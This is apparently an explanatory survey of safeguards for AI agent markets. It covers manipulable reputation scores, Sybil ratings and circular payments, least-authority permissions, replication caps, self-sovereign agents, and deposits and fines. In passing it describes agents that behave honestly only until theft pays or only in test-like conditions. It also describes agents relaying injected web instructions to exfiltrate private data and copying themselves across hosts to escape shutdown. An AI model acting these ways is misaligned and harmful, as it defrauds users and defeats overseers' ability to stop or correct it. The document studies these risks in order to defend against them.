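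The agents answered multiple-choice exam questions in groups of five. When the experimenters told three of the five to give misleading reasoning, accuracy was 83.0% with the reputation system and 33.3% without it. With no hostile agents, the figures were 88.2% and 86.9%. The system gave strong protection against a hostile majority, but the same model answering alone got 81.7% right, so under attack the group was hardly better than one honest agent. The judges could also have answered most of the questions themselves, whereas a buyer who hires a specialist often can't do the specialist's work and would find it harder to spot a misleading answer.

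A low score is also useless if buyers never see it. In Cairn, an agent can describe a task and search for tools that others have used for similar work. Chard and colleagues tested this with 894 searches over 218 tools and data sources. The tool or source that an agent had used was among the first five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad. Reports of failure tend to resemble the task description less than reports of success do. Buyers should therefore look up the particular agent or tool they intend to use, rather than assume it is safe because a search returned no warnings.

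### What no score can show

A score describes the jobs an agent has done, and the next job may be different. A tester with 300 flawless reports on web pages has shown little about how it would test software for a clinical trial. Even for identical work, 300 successes in a row don't rule out rare failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of such a run. If one failure could cost millions of dollars, the buyer needs an independent check however good the score is.

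An agent may also behave well only until the stakes are high enough. Suppose it earns $10 on each of 100 honest jobs and then receives one from which it can steal $50,000. Its score is excellent when trusting it is most dangerous. Similarly, in Chard and colleagues' simulation, the system could catch agents that turned bad only after they had let customers down. The owner may not have planned the theft. The model may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble tests, and neither the owner nor the customers would know until it met one that didn't. A market can limit the loss by keeping the value of jobs in proportion to an agent's record, although an agent intent on theft could build a longer record first.

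Finally, the agent that earned the score may no longer be the one doing the work. An owner can sell a well-rated agent or swap its model while keeping the same keys. If ratings never faded, an agent with 100 good ratings would need 100 bad ones before its Beta score fell to 0.5. Fading shortens this delay, but at least one customer must still get bad work before the ratings reflect the change. A market that records software versions could reduce its confidence in the score whenever the version changes. But when a developer updates a model that thousands of owners rent, the owners may not know about the change, and all their agents' scores become less reliable at once.

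## How reputation scores perform in live agent markets

Most tests of reputation systems use simulated agents so that the experimenters know which ones are dishonest. In live markets, researchers don't have this information, but they can observe how people behave when a good score is worth money. They can now do this using public blockchain records of ratings in the ERC-8004 registries and of payments through x402, a protocol that agents use to buy services online.

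### The ERC-8004 registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a draft standard that extends A2A so that agents can assess strangers. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token. The entry points to a file, kept elsewhere, that lists the agent's services.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators can submit a number, with two labels for what it measures. Reviewers may attach proof of payment but don't have to.
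- The validation registry would store the results of independent checks. A checker could repeat the work with a deposit at risk, supply a zero-knowledge proof, or use secure hardware that certifies which program ran.

The validation registry would hold the strongest evidence, but it wasn't yet in use. QuickNode's documentation page *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), updated in April, lists it only on test networks.

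For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the other two registries on three blockchains, from the launch on 29 January to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
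| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of the 173,473 registered agents seem to be operating. Even the small percentages in the second row may overstate how many work, because Xiong and colleagues checked that a file listed a service, not that the service worked. A single description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Empty entries can have innocent explanations, such as reserving an identity before launch, but the number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of working agents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains in August. The two counts aren't strictly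 comparable, because it lists fewer agents on Base than Xiong and colleagues did in May.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an agent's average rating, and the reputation registry met none of them.

1. Ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. On Base, 730 entries were revenue figures, with values up to about 5,000.
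2. A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the score at will. The registry accepts numbers as large as 10<sup>38</sup>. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. A limit of 100 would help less than one might expect, because most agents have few ratings. An agent with one rating of 80 needs only one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.
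3. Each rating must reflect a real transaction. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses.
4. Manipulation must cost more than it can earn. On Base, the median agent among those with traceable income had received $0.70, which is 259 times the median cost of manipulating a score.

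Proof of payment didn't help when reviewers supplied it, since nobody has to verify it. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of ratings with such proof as coming from Sybils, the same share as for ratings without any evidence.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing the first money that each reviewer's account received and flagging reviewers whose money came from the same source. This can produce false alarms, because unrelated customers may receive their first money from the same currency exchange. But the flagged reviewers' behaviour often supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder submitted 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain, and rated only 312 agents.

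For agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A buyer therefore can't correct for manipulation by lowering every score. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, an agent's scores on the two chains were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

The standard warns that a plain average of all ratings is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and it leaves it to other software to choose reviewers and calculate scores. Better software could still use the registry, but it would need a way to identify trustworthy reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating reviewers didn't exist yet.

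### Payments as evidence

Payments look like better evidence than opinions because they cost money. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that, after some adjustments to the scores, agents on Ethereum with more blockchain activity tended to have better reputations, but an agent's owner can create that activity too.

When an agent requests a paid service through x402, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in USDC (a digital token worth one dollar), and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. Agent owners can therefore move money in circles between their own accounts at almost no cost.

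*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21% of them, an account paid itself or the money never left a closed group. In November 2025, three accounts paid themselves 27 million times, then all stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% of payments stayed within a group of linked accounts, usually ones with a common funder. Some of these may be a platform's ordinary bookkeeping, but they aren't purchases by independent customers.

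The value of genuine trade lies somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments that demonstrably went from apparently unrelated payers to services in the main public catalogue, while the upper figure includes every payment that Ling and colleagues couldn't prove fictitious.

### Rating providers by payment flow

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to extract a usable rating from these payments. They did the work at Circle Research, whose parent company, Circle, issues USDC and so gains if more agents pay this way. Their data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

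Anduin starts from the buyer's own purchases, which an attacker can't forge. Suppose buyer A has paid a search service $4 and is considering a translation service. Buyer B has paid each service $8, and buyer C has paid each of them $1. As in Cheng and Friedman's flow-based scores, each payment acts like a pipe whose width is the amount paid. Two routes lead from A to the translation service. Both go through the search service, then one continues through B and the other through C. Ramji and colleagues compare three ways to turn these routes into a rating:

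- Under strict flow, both routes share A's $4 pipe. At most $4 can get through, so the rating is 4.
- Under separate flow, B and C each get their own copy of A's pipe. B's route carries $4 and C's carries $1, so the rating is 5.
- Under pooled flow, B and C share both copies, which makes A's pipe $8 wide. Their own payments could carry $9, so the rating is 8.

Suppose the translation service is a fraud. Its owner can create a thousand false buyers that pay it large sums, and the owner keeps the money. These payments don't affect A's rating of the translation service, because none of the false buyers has paid the search service. To open a route worth $5, they would have to pay the search service $5, which the owner wouldn't get back. Ramji and colleagues prove that, under all three methods, the fraud's rating can't exceed what its owner has spent at providers that A already uses.

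The proof assumes that A's known providers are honest, or at least that the attacker controls none of them. If the attacker owned the search service, or the service secretly returned the attacker's money, opening a route would cost little more than transaction fees. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the fraudulent service, because such a payment would reflect genuine service. But a provider can do good work for months and earn high ratings from its early customers before it starts to cheat.

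### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 90 days before 21 June 2026 and compared them with purchases over the next 30 days. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers were suitable for the test, meaning that they paid a provider they had never used before and that at least two other buyers had paid during the 90 days. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidate providers each.

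The table compares the three flow methods with two simpler ones. Popularity counts everyone who has paid a provider. Collaborative filtering counts only buyers who share a provider with A. The attack costs are for reaching the given position on all 813 buyers' lists.

| Method | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Share of the 813 buyers' spending | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
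|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% | $50 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% | $898 |
| Separate flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% | $494 |
| Pooled flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% | $554 |

Pooled flow predicted purchases about as well as collaborative filtering and was 23 times as expensive to attack. Under collaborative filtering, a false buyer counts in full after one tiny payment to a provider used by the buyer whose purchases are being predicted. Strict flow often gives several providers the same rating, so it rarely picks out the right one. Popularity scores are expensive to manipulate only near the top of the ranking, where an attacker has to overtake the market's most popular providers.

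The accuracy of pooled flow rose to 23.6% with a different way of weighting payments, and to 25.5% when Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer paid instead of the amount. Counting days is a promising defence because an attacker would have to wait as well as pay, but the researchers didn't estimate what the delay would cost.

The 20% figure overstates how well large buyers are protected. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, but an attacker could reach first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that. The market was also tiny. The 79 biggest buyers accounted for 91% of the spending, and the other 734 had spent about $5 each in three months.

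A rating can predict purchases without identifying good providers. An x402 buyer normally pays before seeing the result, so a payment for useless work raises the rating as much as a payment for good work. In the data, 51% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment. Some of these buyers may have needed the service only once and others may have been disappointed, but both kinds of payment count as recommendations in the rating.

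The accuracy may not carry over to independent buyers either. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an account to itself, but they report no check for linked accounts, which Ling and colleagues found to be common. If one owner ran the same program on several of the 813 buyer accounts, each account's purchases would be easy to predict from the others'. Anduin also cannot help a buyer with no past purchases, or a provider that none of the buyer's fellow customers has tried.

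### Checks before relying on a score

These results suggest five checks for anyone who plans to use a score:

1. Send test requests to a sample of the listed agents to find out how many work.
2. Recalculate the scores with all reviewers who share a funder counted as one. This will wrongly merge some honest reviewers. If an agent has no independent ratings left, treat it as a newcomer.
3. Make sure that all the ratings use one scale, and take the median instead of the average. An attacker needs about half of all ratings to control a median.
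4. Match each rating to an earlier payment from the reviewer to that agent, then check whether the money came back.
5. Estimate what it would cost to fake the score, and keep the total value at risk below that. If $291 buys first place on a company's list, the company shouldn't entrust strangers with more than $291 of work in total on the strength of the ranking. The limit has to cover all jobs together, because a fraudster can use one good score to win several.

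A market's operator can run these checks once for everyone and hide the agents that fail. On a permissionless network, each buyer's software has to run them. Some services already help. Helixa, for example, ignores the ERC-8004 average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, but it protects only the buyers who use it. Xiong and colleagues recommend building a standard Sybil filter into ERC-8004, along with fixed scales and a limit on each reviewer's influence.

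### What one-cent purchases can't reveal

Suppose an agent passes all five checks, answers biology questions for a cent each, and has made 100,000 genuine sales without a failure. If no customer has asked for help making a dangerous virus, the record contains no evidence of how the agent would respond, however many ordinary sales it includes.

Payments can even raise the rating of a harmful agent, because the victims of a catastrophe are usually not the customers. Someone who buys malicious software will buy more if it works. Under a payment-flow rating, those purchases raise the seller's rating for other buyers who use the same suppliers, while the people whose computers the software damages cannot affect the rating. An agent that refused to sell the software would lose those payments and rank lower.

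A reputation score that falls only after bad work also doesn't protect against an agent whose first serious failure kills people. Someone has to test how an agent handles dangerous requests before it gets access to anything that could cause deaths, however good its sales record is.

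## Limiting what agents can use and do

Limits on an agent's money, computing power, data and tools reduce the damage it can do, whatever its goals. An agent that nobody has tested on dangerous requests can still do harmless work if it has no access to anything dangerous. These limits are also easier to apply than judgements about whether an agent is trustworthy, since a payment service can reject a purchase without knowing why the agent attempted it.

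### Quotas and new agents

The simplest limit is a fixed quota, such as $100 of spending an hour. An owner's possible loss depends on both the quota and how long a fault goes unnoticed. If the owner checks the accounts once a day, a faulty agent with that quota can waste $2,400 between checks. If the agent's normal work costs about $300 a day, a daily quota of $400 would protect the owner better and rarely interrupt that work. Each resource needs its own quota, because an agent with no money left can still flood a free service with requests.

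An agent can escape a quota by creating other agents. If each identity may spend $100, 1,000 identities may spend $100,000. The total stays at $100 if a parent must instead divide its own $100 among the agents it creates. For example, it might keep $40 and give $30 to each of two new agents. If one of those creates five more, all six have to share its $30. The payment system has to deduct the money from the parent before the new agent can spend it, or both could spend the same $30.

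This only works if every new agent gets its budget from a parent. An owner who registers 1,000 agents separately would get 1,000 fresh budgets, so the market should set one quota for each legal owner, which requires the identity checks described earlier. The quota should also limit total spending instead of the starting balance, because agents could otherwise spend their earnings to exceed it.

If a parent agent lets 1,000 agents read its customer database, each of them can read all of it, whereas money shared among them would be divided. The designer therefore has to decide which records each new agent can read and which operations it can perform with its tools.

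### Early designs

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler considered both problems for ordinary software in *Markets and Computation* (1988). They proposed that programs should buy storage and processor time from each other. A program that starts others would have to fund them from its own money, so it would gain no resources by copying itself. To control access, they relied on references that programs can't forge. A program could use another program only if it had created that program or received a reference to it from one that already had it. Programmers call such a reference a capability, in the sense of a permission rather than a skill.

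The design needs trusted underlying software to keep the accounts and prevent forgery. In *A Proposed Design for Distributed Artificial General Intelligence* (2008), Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, tried to plan a system without a central authority. He proposed that many independently developed, competing narrow AI systems exchange messages through a protocol called competitive message routing. Mahoney assumes that the average message is a burden to whoever receives it, because storing it uses some of a machine's resources and reading it takes a person's time, which is worth much more.

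The protocol requires each participant to discard duplicates and any message it has already passed on. Because some participants will ignore these rules, participants also rank one another by reputation and choose whose messages to accept. An agent therefore has to earn other agents' storage and attention. Ranking can protect a participant from spam, but it doesn't cap an agent's total use, since the agent can keep trying new participants however many have refused it. Ranking also depends on reputation scores, which were very cheap to manipulate in the ERC-8004 registries.

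### Least authority

Under the principle of least authority, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated a version of it for computer systems in 1975. The easiest way to approximate this is to tie permissions to roles. In the four-layer framework, Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent register roles such as "data analyst", and the market would link each role to particular tools and database tables. Roles are simple to manage but too broad, because each role has to cover everything anyone in it might need. If the dishonest tester registered as a "code tester", it might be able to read every customer's code even though its job required access to only one program. An owner can also register whichever role offers the most access, so the market should require certificates for powerful roles.

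*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes narrower permissions that depend on the stakes. For routine work that is easy to reverse, an agent could have standing permissions based on its certificates, its reputation or the organisation it belongs to. In a hospital or a power station, it would get access only when a task requires it and lose that access when the task ends, and a person might have to approve it first. A permission could allow an agent to read certain rows of a table but not change them. Agents with little reputation would also face a cap on the value of each transaction.

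Giving an agent only the permissions it needs, known as least authority, helps even when the agent is honest. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write in the folder holding a company's billing records. A user told it to save output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, because the compiler used its own authority to do something the user had no right to do. An agent makes the same mistake when it follows instructions hidden in a web page. Least authority limits what an attacker can gain by deceiving the agent, though it doesn't prevent the deception.

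Some permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together. Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a malicious instruction in the untrusted content, follow it and send the private data to the attacker. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues advise against giving all three to one agent.

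Having separate agents read web pages, access data and send messages isn't enough to stop an attack if the agents can communicate freely. One agent can read a malicious page and pass its instruction to a second, which fetches the data and hands it to a third to send. A designer therefore also has to limit what passes between agents. Tomašev and colleagues' framework would divide the market into compartments, so that an agent that runs code couldn't directly call an agent with access to data. The request would have to go through a slower, monitored gateway.

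### Permissions that shrink on delegation

When one agent hires another, it has to share some of its access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* requires the permissions to shrink at each step. If A hires B and B hires C, then

P<sub>C</sub> ⊆ P<sub>B</sub> ⊆ P<sub>A</sub>

P is the set of things an agent may do, and ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

Suppose the drug company lets the analyst's agent read one table of protein measurements until Friday and spend up to $500. The tester needs only the analyst's code and some data to run it on, so the analyst's agent gives the tester the code, 50 invented rows, two hours and a budget of $40. If a criminal takes over the tester, the criminal gets the code, 50 worthless rows and at most $40. If the analyst's agent had passed on its own password, the criminal would have got the real measurements.

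*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential that could carry such a permission. The human owner signs a statement that specifies the agent, what it may do, and when the permission starts and ends. No other agent can use the statement. It expires automatically, and the owner can revoke it early if the agent misbehaves. The paper separates this temporary authority from ownership, which identifies the person responsible for the agent.

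An agent that can use a tool safely may still be a poor judge of who else should have it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "meta-permissions", which control what an agent may pass on. For example, the analyst's agent might be free to share code but need an outside checker's approval to share measurements.

They would also cancel permissions automatically along the whole chain if an agent's reputation suddenly dropped or a monitoring system detected suspicious behaviour. This could stop a hijacked agent quickly if services check often for cancelled credentials. A service that checks once an hour may accept a cancelled credential for up to an hour. The larger problem is that a rival could trigger the cancellation with fake ratings. Until scores are harder to fake, a sudden drop should lead to a lower spending cap and a review, and full cancellation should require evidence that a rival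 can't fake.

### Caps on growth

A group can also grow by recruiting agents or raising money from outside. Tomašev and colleagues' framework would tighten limits automatically if a group took an unusual share of computing power, an agent created others unusually quickly, or success on test tasks suddenly jumped. The market could then isolate the agents and impose strict quotas on them.

The limits have to tighten early because copying can make the number of agents grow exponentially. If every agent creates one more each hour, a single agent becomes 1,024 after ten hours and over a million after twenty. Even if growth were capped at 10% a day, 1,000 agents could become more than 17,000 in a month, so the market also needs a ceiling on the total number of agents.

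Honest projects can grow just as fast. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a hospital might add hundreds during an epidemic. An automatic cap should slow a group down while a person checks what it is doing, and owners should be able to request a higher cap before a large job. The market also needs a way to identify which agents belong together. A shared owner or parent is good evidence, but agents with different owners can cooperate just as closely.

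### Caps on concentration

A group that grows slowly may come to dominate a market without ever triggering a cap on growth. Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any agent, owner or group from acquiring an outsized share of power and computing resources, though they don't specify how large a share that is. They suggest taxing excessive accumulation and carrying out extra inspections of groups that seek power excessively.

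Suppose a market sets a ceiling of 20% of its computing power for each company. Five companies could control all of it. If they all let the same orchestrator assign their agents' work, whoever controls the orchestrator controls the whole market, even though no company has exceeded the ceiling. The ceiling should therefore apply to whoever directs the agents as well as to their owners.

Owners could also get around a ceiling by buying each other's allowances. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) discusses a currency for agents that owners could exchange for computing time or for a budget of actions in the outside world. If 1,000 owners receive equal allowances and one company buys 600 of those allowances, it controls 60% of the total. A ban on trading would prevent this but waste allowances that owners don't need. It would be better to let owners sell what they don't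 use and limit how much any buyer can hold.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal power either, because early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. A cap also works only within the market that applies it. *Virtual Agent Economies* points out that no single actor controls how closely the agent economy connects to the human one. A group that reaches its limit on one platform can expand on another, and a platform with strict caps may lose business. Only a rule that covers all large platforms, or the companies that supply them with computing power, would prevent this.

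### Who enforces a limit

An agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt such as "don't spend more than $100", but the service that handles the money can enforce the limit by refusing to pay more. The same applies to computing power, data and tools, so the limits a designer can enforce depend on who supplies each resource.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce limits | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|
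| Single-operator swarm | The operator's software; the cloud provider, for the whole account | Agents that get around the software, as in the Hugging Face attack |
| Operated agent market | The platform, for everything that passes through it | Deals that agents make elsewhere |
| Permissionless network | The protocol, for assets on its ledger; hosts and payment services, for individual agents | Computing, data and messages outside the ledger |
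| Decentralised training | The organiser, for access to the run; each contributor, for its own machines | Copies of published weights |

A cloud provider can cap how many machines an account rents, but it usually doesn't know what they are used for. A platform operator knows more because it handles the agent's requests, and it can reject particular operations. On a blockchain, an agent's owner can keep money in a smart contract that blocks payments above a set amount. The agent can't get an exception, but the contract controls only the money inside it.

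Hardware can enforce limits too. A secure area of a processor can prove to outsiders that it is running a particular program, such as one that restricts an agent. However, the same technology can protect an agent from its owner. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an agent can generate its own keys inside secure hardware and seal them there. Nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can then extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place.

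### Agents that pay their own way

Most limits assume that an agent depends on an owner who can stop paying. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine what happens when it doesn't. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources it needs and acts without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels:

1. The owner pays for everything and can stop the agent by closing its account.
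2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but the company that hosts it can still shut it down.
3. The agent copies itself to other hosts, so no single host can stop it.
4. The agent also changes its methods when prices, rules or defences change.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected income covers the cost of running the model, using tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a claim by the AI company MiniMax that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 a week left for its other expenses. The two figures come from different systems, and one good week doesn't show that an agent can keep earning that much, but they suggest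 that agents are close to being able to break even.

Other evidence is less favourable to such agents. Qu and colleagues report that one of the best agents had a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. That result dates from 2025, so it offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026. Qu and colleagues also note that errors can accumulate over long tasks and that an agent that modifies itself may get worse at things it used to do well.

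The third level depends on whether the copies multiply faster than hosts remove them. If the number of copies grows by 25% a day through copying and hosts remove 20% a day, the population grows by 5% a day and more than quadruples in a month. If hosts remove 30% a day instead, it falls by almost four fifths in a month. Each copy also has to earn enough to cover its running costs, and 100 copies that write similar blogs will compete for the same readers.

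Spore.fun, which opened in 2024, is one partial example. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, launch digital tokens to raise money, and create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that some agents survived and others died out under market pressure, that agents exploited features of the platform, and that later generations behaved differently from each other. Qu and colleagues point out that most such projects depend on selling meme coins (joke currencies), so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

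Owners usually want the profits, so they have reason to keep some control. If all the copies share one wallet, the owner can stop them by withdrawing the money they need to run. If each copy instead has a private wallet and sends part of its surplus to the owner, the owner has less power to stop it. Qu and colleagues expect both arrangements to appear before fully independent wallets. But an agent can keep running after its owner loses interest or dies. Services could reduce this risk by accepting only credentials that a living owner has recently renewed, though an agent would still have its money and could look for services without this requirement.

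### What controls remain

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents need blockchains because they have no legal status and can't get the identity documents that banks require. On a blockchain, an agent can create an identity and start trading immediately. But if an agent works for someone, it can use an account that the agent's owner opened. The banks' requirements mainly exclude agents that nobody will take responsibility for, which is a good reason to keep those requirements for large payments.

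Nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level, as Qu and colleagues emphasise, but companies can still restrict how an agent uses the money in it. Circle can freeze the USDC held at an address. A facilitator can decline to process an agent's x402 payments, and an exchange can refuse to convert its earnings into ordinary money. An agent could avoid these companies by using a currency without an issuer, but fewer sellers would accept it. Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze or seize such an agent's funds, and people who enabled or profited from the agent would remain liable.

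Hosts have the most direct control because every agent must run somewhere. They could verify customers before large rentals and look for accounts that automatically rent more and more machines. Tests that distinguish people from programs, which Qu and colleagues also suggest, will become less useful as models get better at passing them. Companies that sell access to models can also cut off an agent, unless it runs a model with open weights.

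Chip suppliers can refuse to sell to a host, but they normally can't control what a chip does after the sale. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the supplier renews a licence. This would give suppliers lasting influence over hosts that tolerate dangerous agents. But a chip may serve many customers, so refusing to renew its licence would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

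Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't eliminate them, because some host will accept them. This is probably true, but making them rarer is still worthwhile. An agent confined to a few obscure hosts has less computing power and fewer customers, and is easier to watch. For harms that a single agent could cause, such as helping to make a biological weapon, limits on what suppliers will provide are more reliable. For example, a laboratory can refuse to synthesise dangerous DNA for unverified customers without knowing where the agent runs.

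### What limits cost

Hyland and colleagues want developers to build large systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities. Some limits would be hard, such as a ban on outside communication or a fixed computing budget, and others soft, such as a penalty for large effects on the environment. The researchers accept that such a system will have less general capability for the same computing power, but they consider this worthwhile because overseers can verify each part and isolate failures.

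They offer arguments for this tradeoff but no measurements of it. The loss in performance probably varies greatly between tasks, since dividing the work improved financial analysis but worsened planning in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments didn't restrict permissions, so a real system with strict limits might lose more performance. When splitting a task makes the results much worse, it is better to use one capable agent and limit its tools.

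Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended research and strategic planning may need general agents, and that useful and dangerous abilities often can't be separated. An agent that can plan a vaccine trial, for example, has many of the skills needed to plan an attack. They therefore propose separating knowledge from authority. One agent could design an experiment, a second could order the materials, and a person could approve the order. This protects against a mistake or a single corrupted agent, but it works less well against copies of one model that share a flaw, or against a planner that can persuade the person to approve.

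The orchestrator is another weak point, because it needs broad knowledge to assign the work. If it can also use every tool, the system is again a single powerful agent with some helpers. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators a narrow mandate, having several orchestrators check each other, and referring dangerous decisions to people. In the drug company's case, the orchestrator could choose which agent analyses the data but could not itself read the data or pay the agent.

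### Who limits the limiters

Every limit gives power to whoever can change it. A platform that sells its own agents could set low quotas for competitors and justify them as a safety measure. A government could have a host cut off the agents that journalists use. Removing all limits wouldn't solve this problem, because the owners with the most money and computing power would then decide what others could do. But the potential for abuse is a strong reason to restrict the people who set the limits.

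A market's operator can restrict agents fairly by applying the same quotas to its own agents, publishing the reasons for each restriction and letting agents' owners appeal to someone it can't dismiss. Emergency restrictions should expire unless an outside body renews them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes writing permission rules as code, which organisations could test before using. If an operator published this code, outsiders could check whether the rules favoured anyone.

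Publication conflicts with another recommendation from Tomašev and colleagues, to hide the monitoring system's details so that agents can't stay just below the thresholds. But an operator with secret thresholds can apply them unfairly without anyone noticing. The operator could publish the rules and give the exact thresholds only to independent auditors, who would compare how it treated its own agents and its rivals'. On a permissionless network, the code is usually public already, but whoever can update it has the same power as an operator, even if the network is described as having no operator.

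## Setting fees, deposits and fines

A quota does not discourage harm below its limit. An agent allowed to send 10,000 messages a day can use all of them to waste other agents' time, at no cost to its owner. A network can also charge owners for harmful conduct, which gives them a financial reason to avoid it.

### Charging for harm to others

Useful work can harm outsiders as a side effect. Economists call this harm an externality, and in 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed taxing it. Tomašev and colleagues would charge agents that use a disproportionate amount of computing power, pollute shared information or add to the risk of a wider failure.

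One example is a shared database that agents search by meaning. If one agent fills it with near-duplicates, everyone else's searches become less accurate and more expensive. The database would therefore compare each new entry with verified ones, charging a high fee if the entry was 95% redundant and a low fee if it added new, verifiable information. Suppose a duplicate costs other users $2 in total and is worth 50 cents to the agent that adds it. With a $2 fee, the agent will leave it out.

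But similarity is only a rough measure of harm. If a second laboratory confirms a result about a protein, its report will closely resemble the first but still be valuable. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each application would need its own way to estimate the value of information. An agent could also avoid the fee by making something up, so the database has to check that entries are true as well as new.

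### Charging for each interaction

When messages cost almost nothing, an agent can flood others with offers or probe thousands of them for weaknesses. In the 1970s, the economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on currency trades to discourage rapid speculation, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar tax on interactions between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, a million probes would cost $1,000, while an agent sending 200 messages a day would pay 20 cents a day.

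The same charge would add 10% to a typical one-cent x402 purchase. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, so it would affect a lot of legitimate trade. It would also penalise careful agents, which send more messages because they ask questions and check answers. A free daily allowance for each legal owner, with rising charges above it, would avoid most of these problems. But a company that runs all its agents itself would pay nothing for their internal messages, so high charges would favour large companies over networks of independent owners. A small charge also won't stop an attacker who expects to make $1 million from those million probes.

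### How large a deposit has to be

A fine is useless if the offender can't be found or can't pay. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require a stake before an agent accepts a high-consequence task. The stake is a deposit that the agent or its owner forfeits if the agent breaks the rules. If an independent AI overseer confirmed that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the victim or an insurance pool.

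Suppose a breach earns the agent G more than honest work would, the market proves the breach with probability p, and the agent then forfeits a stake of S. On average, the breach earns G − pS. It is unprofitable only if

pS > G

If the agent's gain from misconduct (G) is $1,000 and the chance of catching it (p) is 10%, the stake must exceed $10,000. This assumes the agent keeps its gain even when caught.

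Each job needs its own stake. Otherwise an agent could commit 20 breaches at once and gain $20,000 while risking $10,000.

The market will also punish some honest agents by mistake. If it wrongly takes the stake after 0.1% of honest jobs, a $10,000 stake costs an honest agent an average of $10 a job. An agent that earns $8 a job will leave. Wrongful forfeiture also weakens deterrence, because honesty no longer protects the stake completely. If q is the rate of wrongful forfeiture, the full condition is

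(p − q)S > G

If the market wrongly punishes honest agents on 0.1% of jobs, the minimum stake rises only slightly, to about $10,100. At 5%, the minimum would be $20,000 and honest agents would lose an average of $1,000 a job. If the market punished honest and dishonest agents equally often, no stake would be large enough. Improving detection is usually better than demanding a larger stake. If the market proved half of all breaches, a stake just over $2,000 would be enough, and the 0.1% error rate would cost honest agents an average of only $2 a job.

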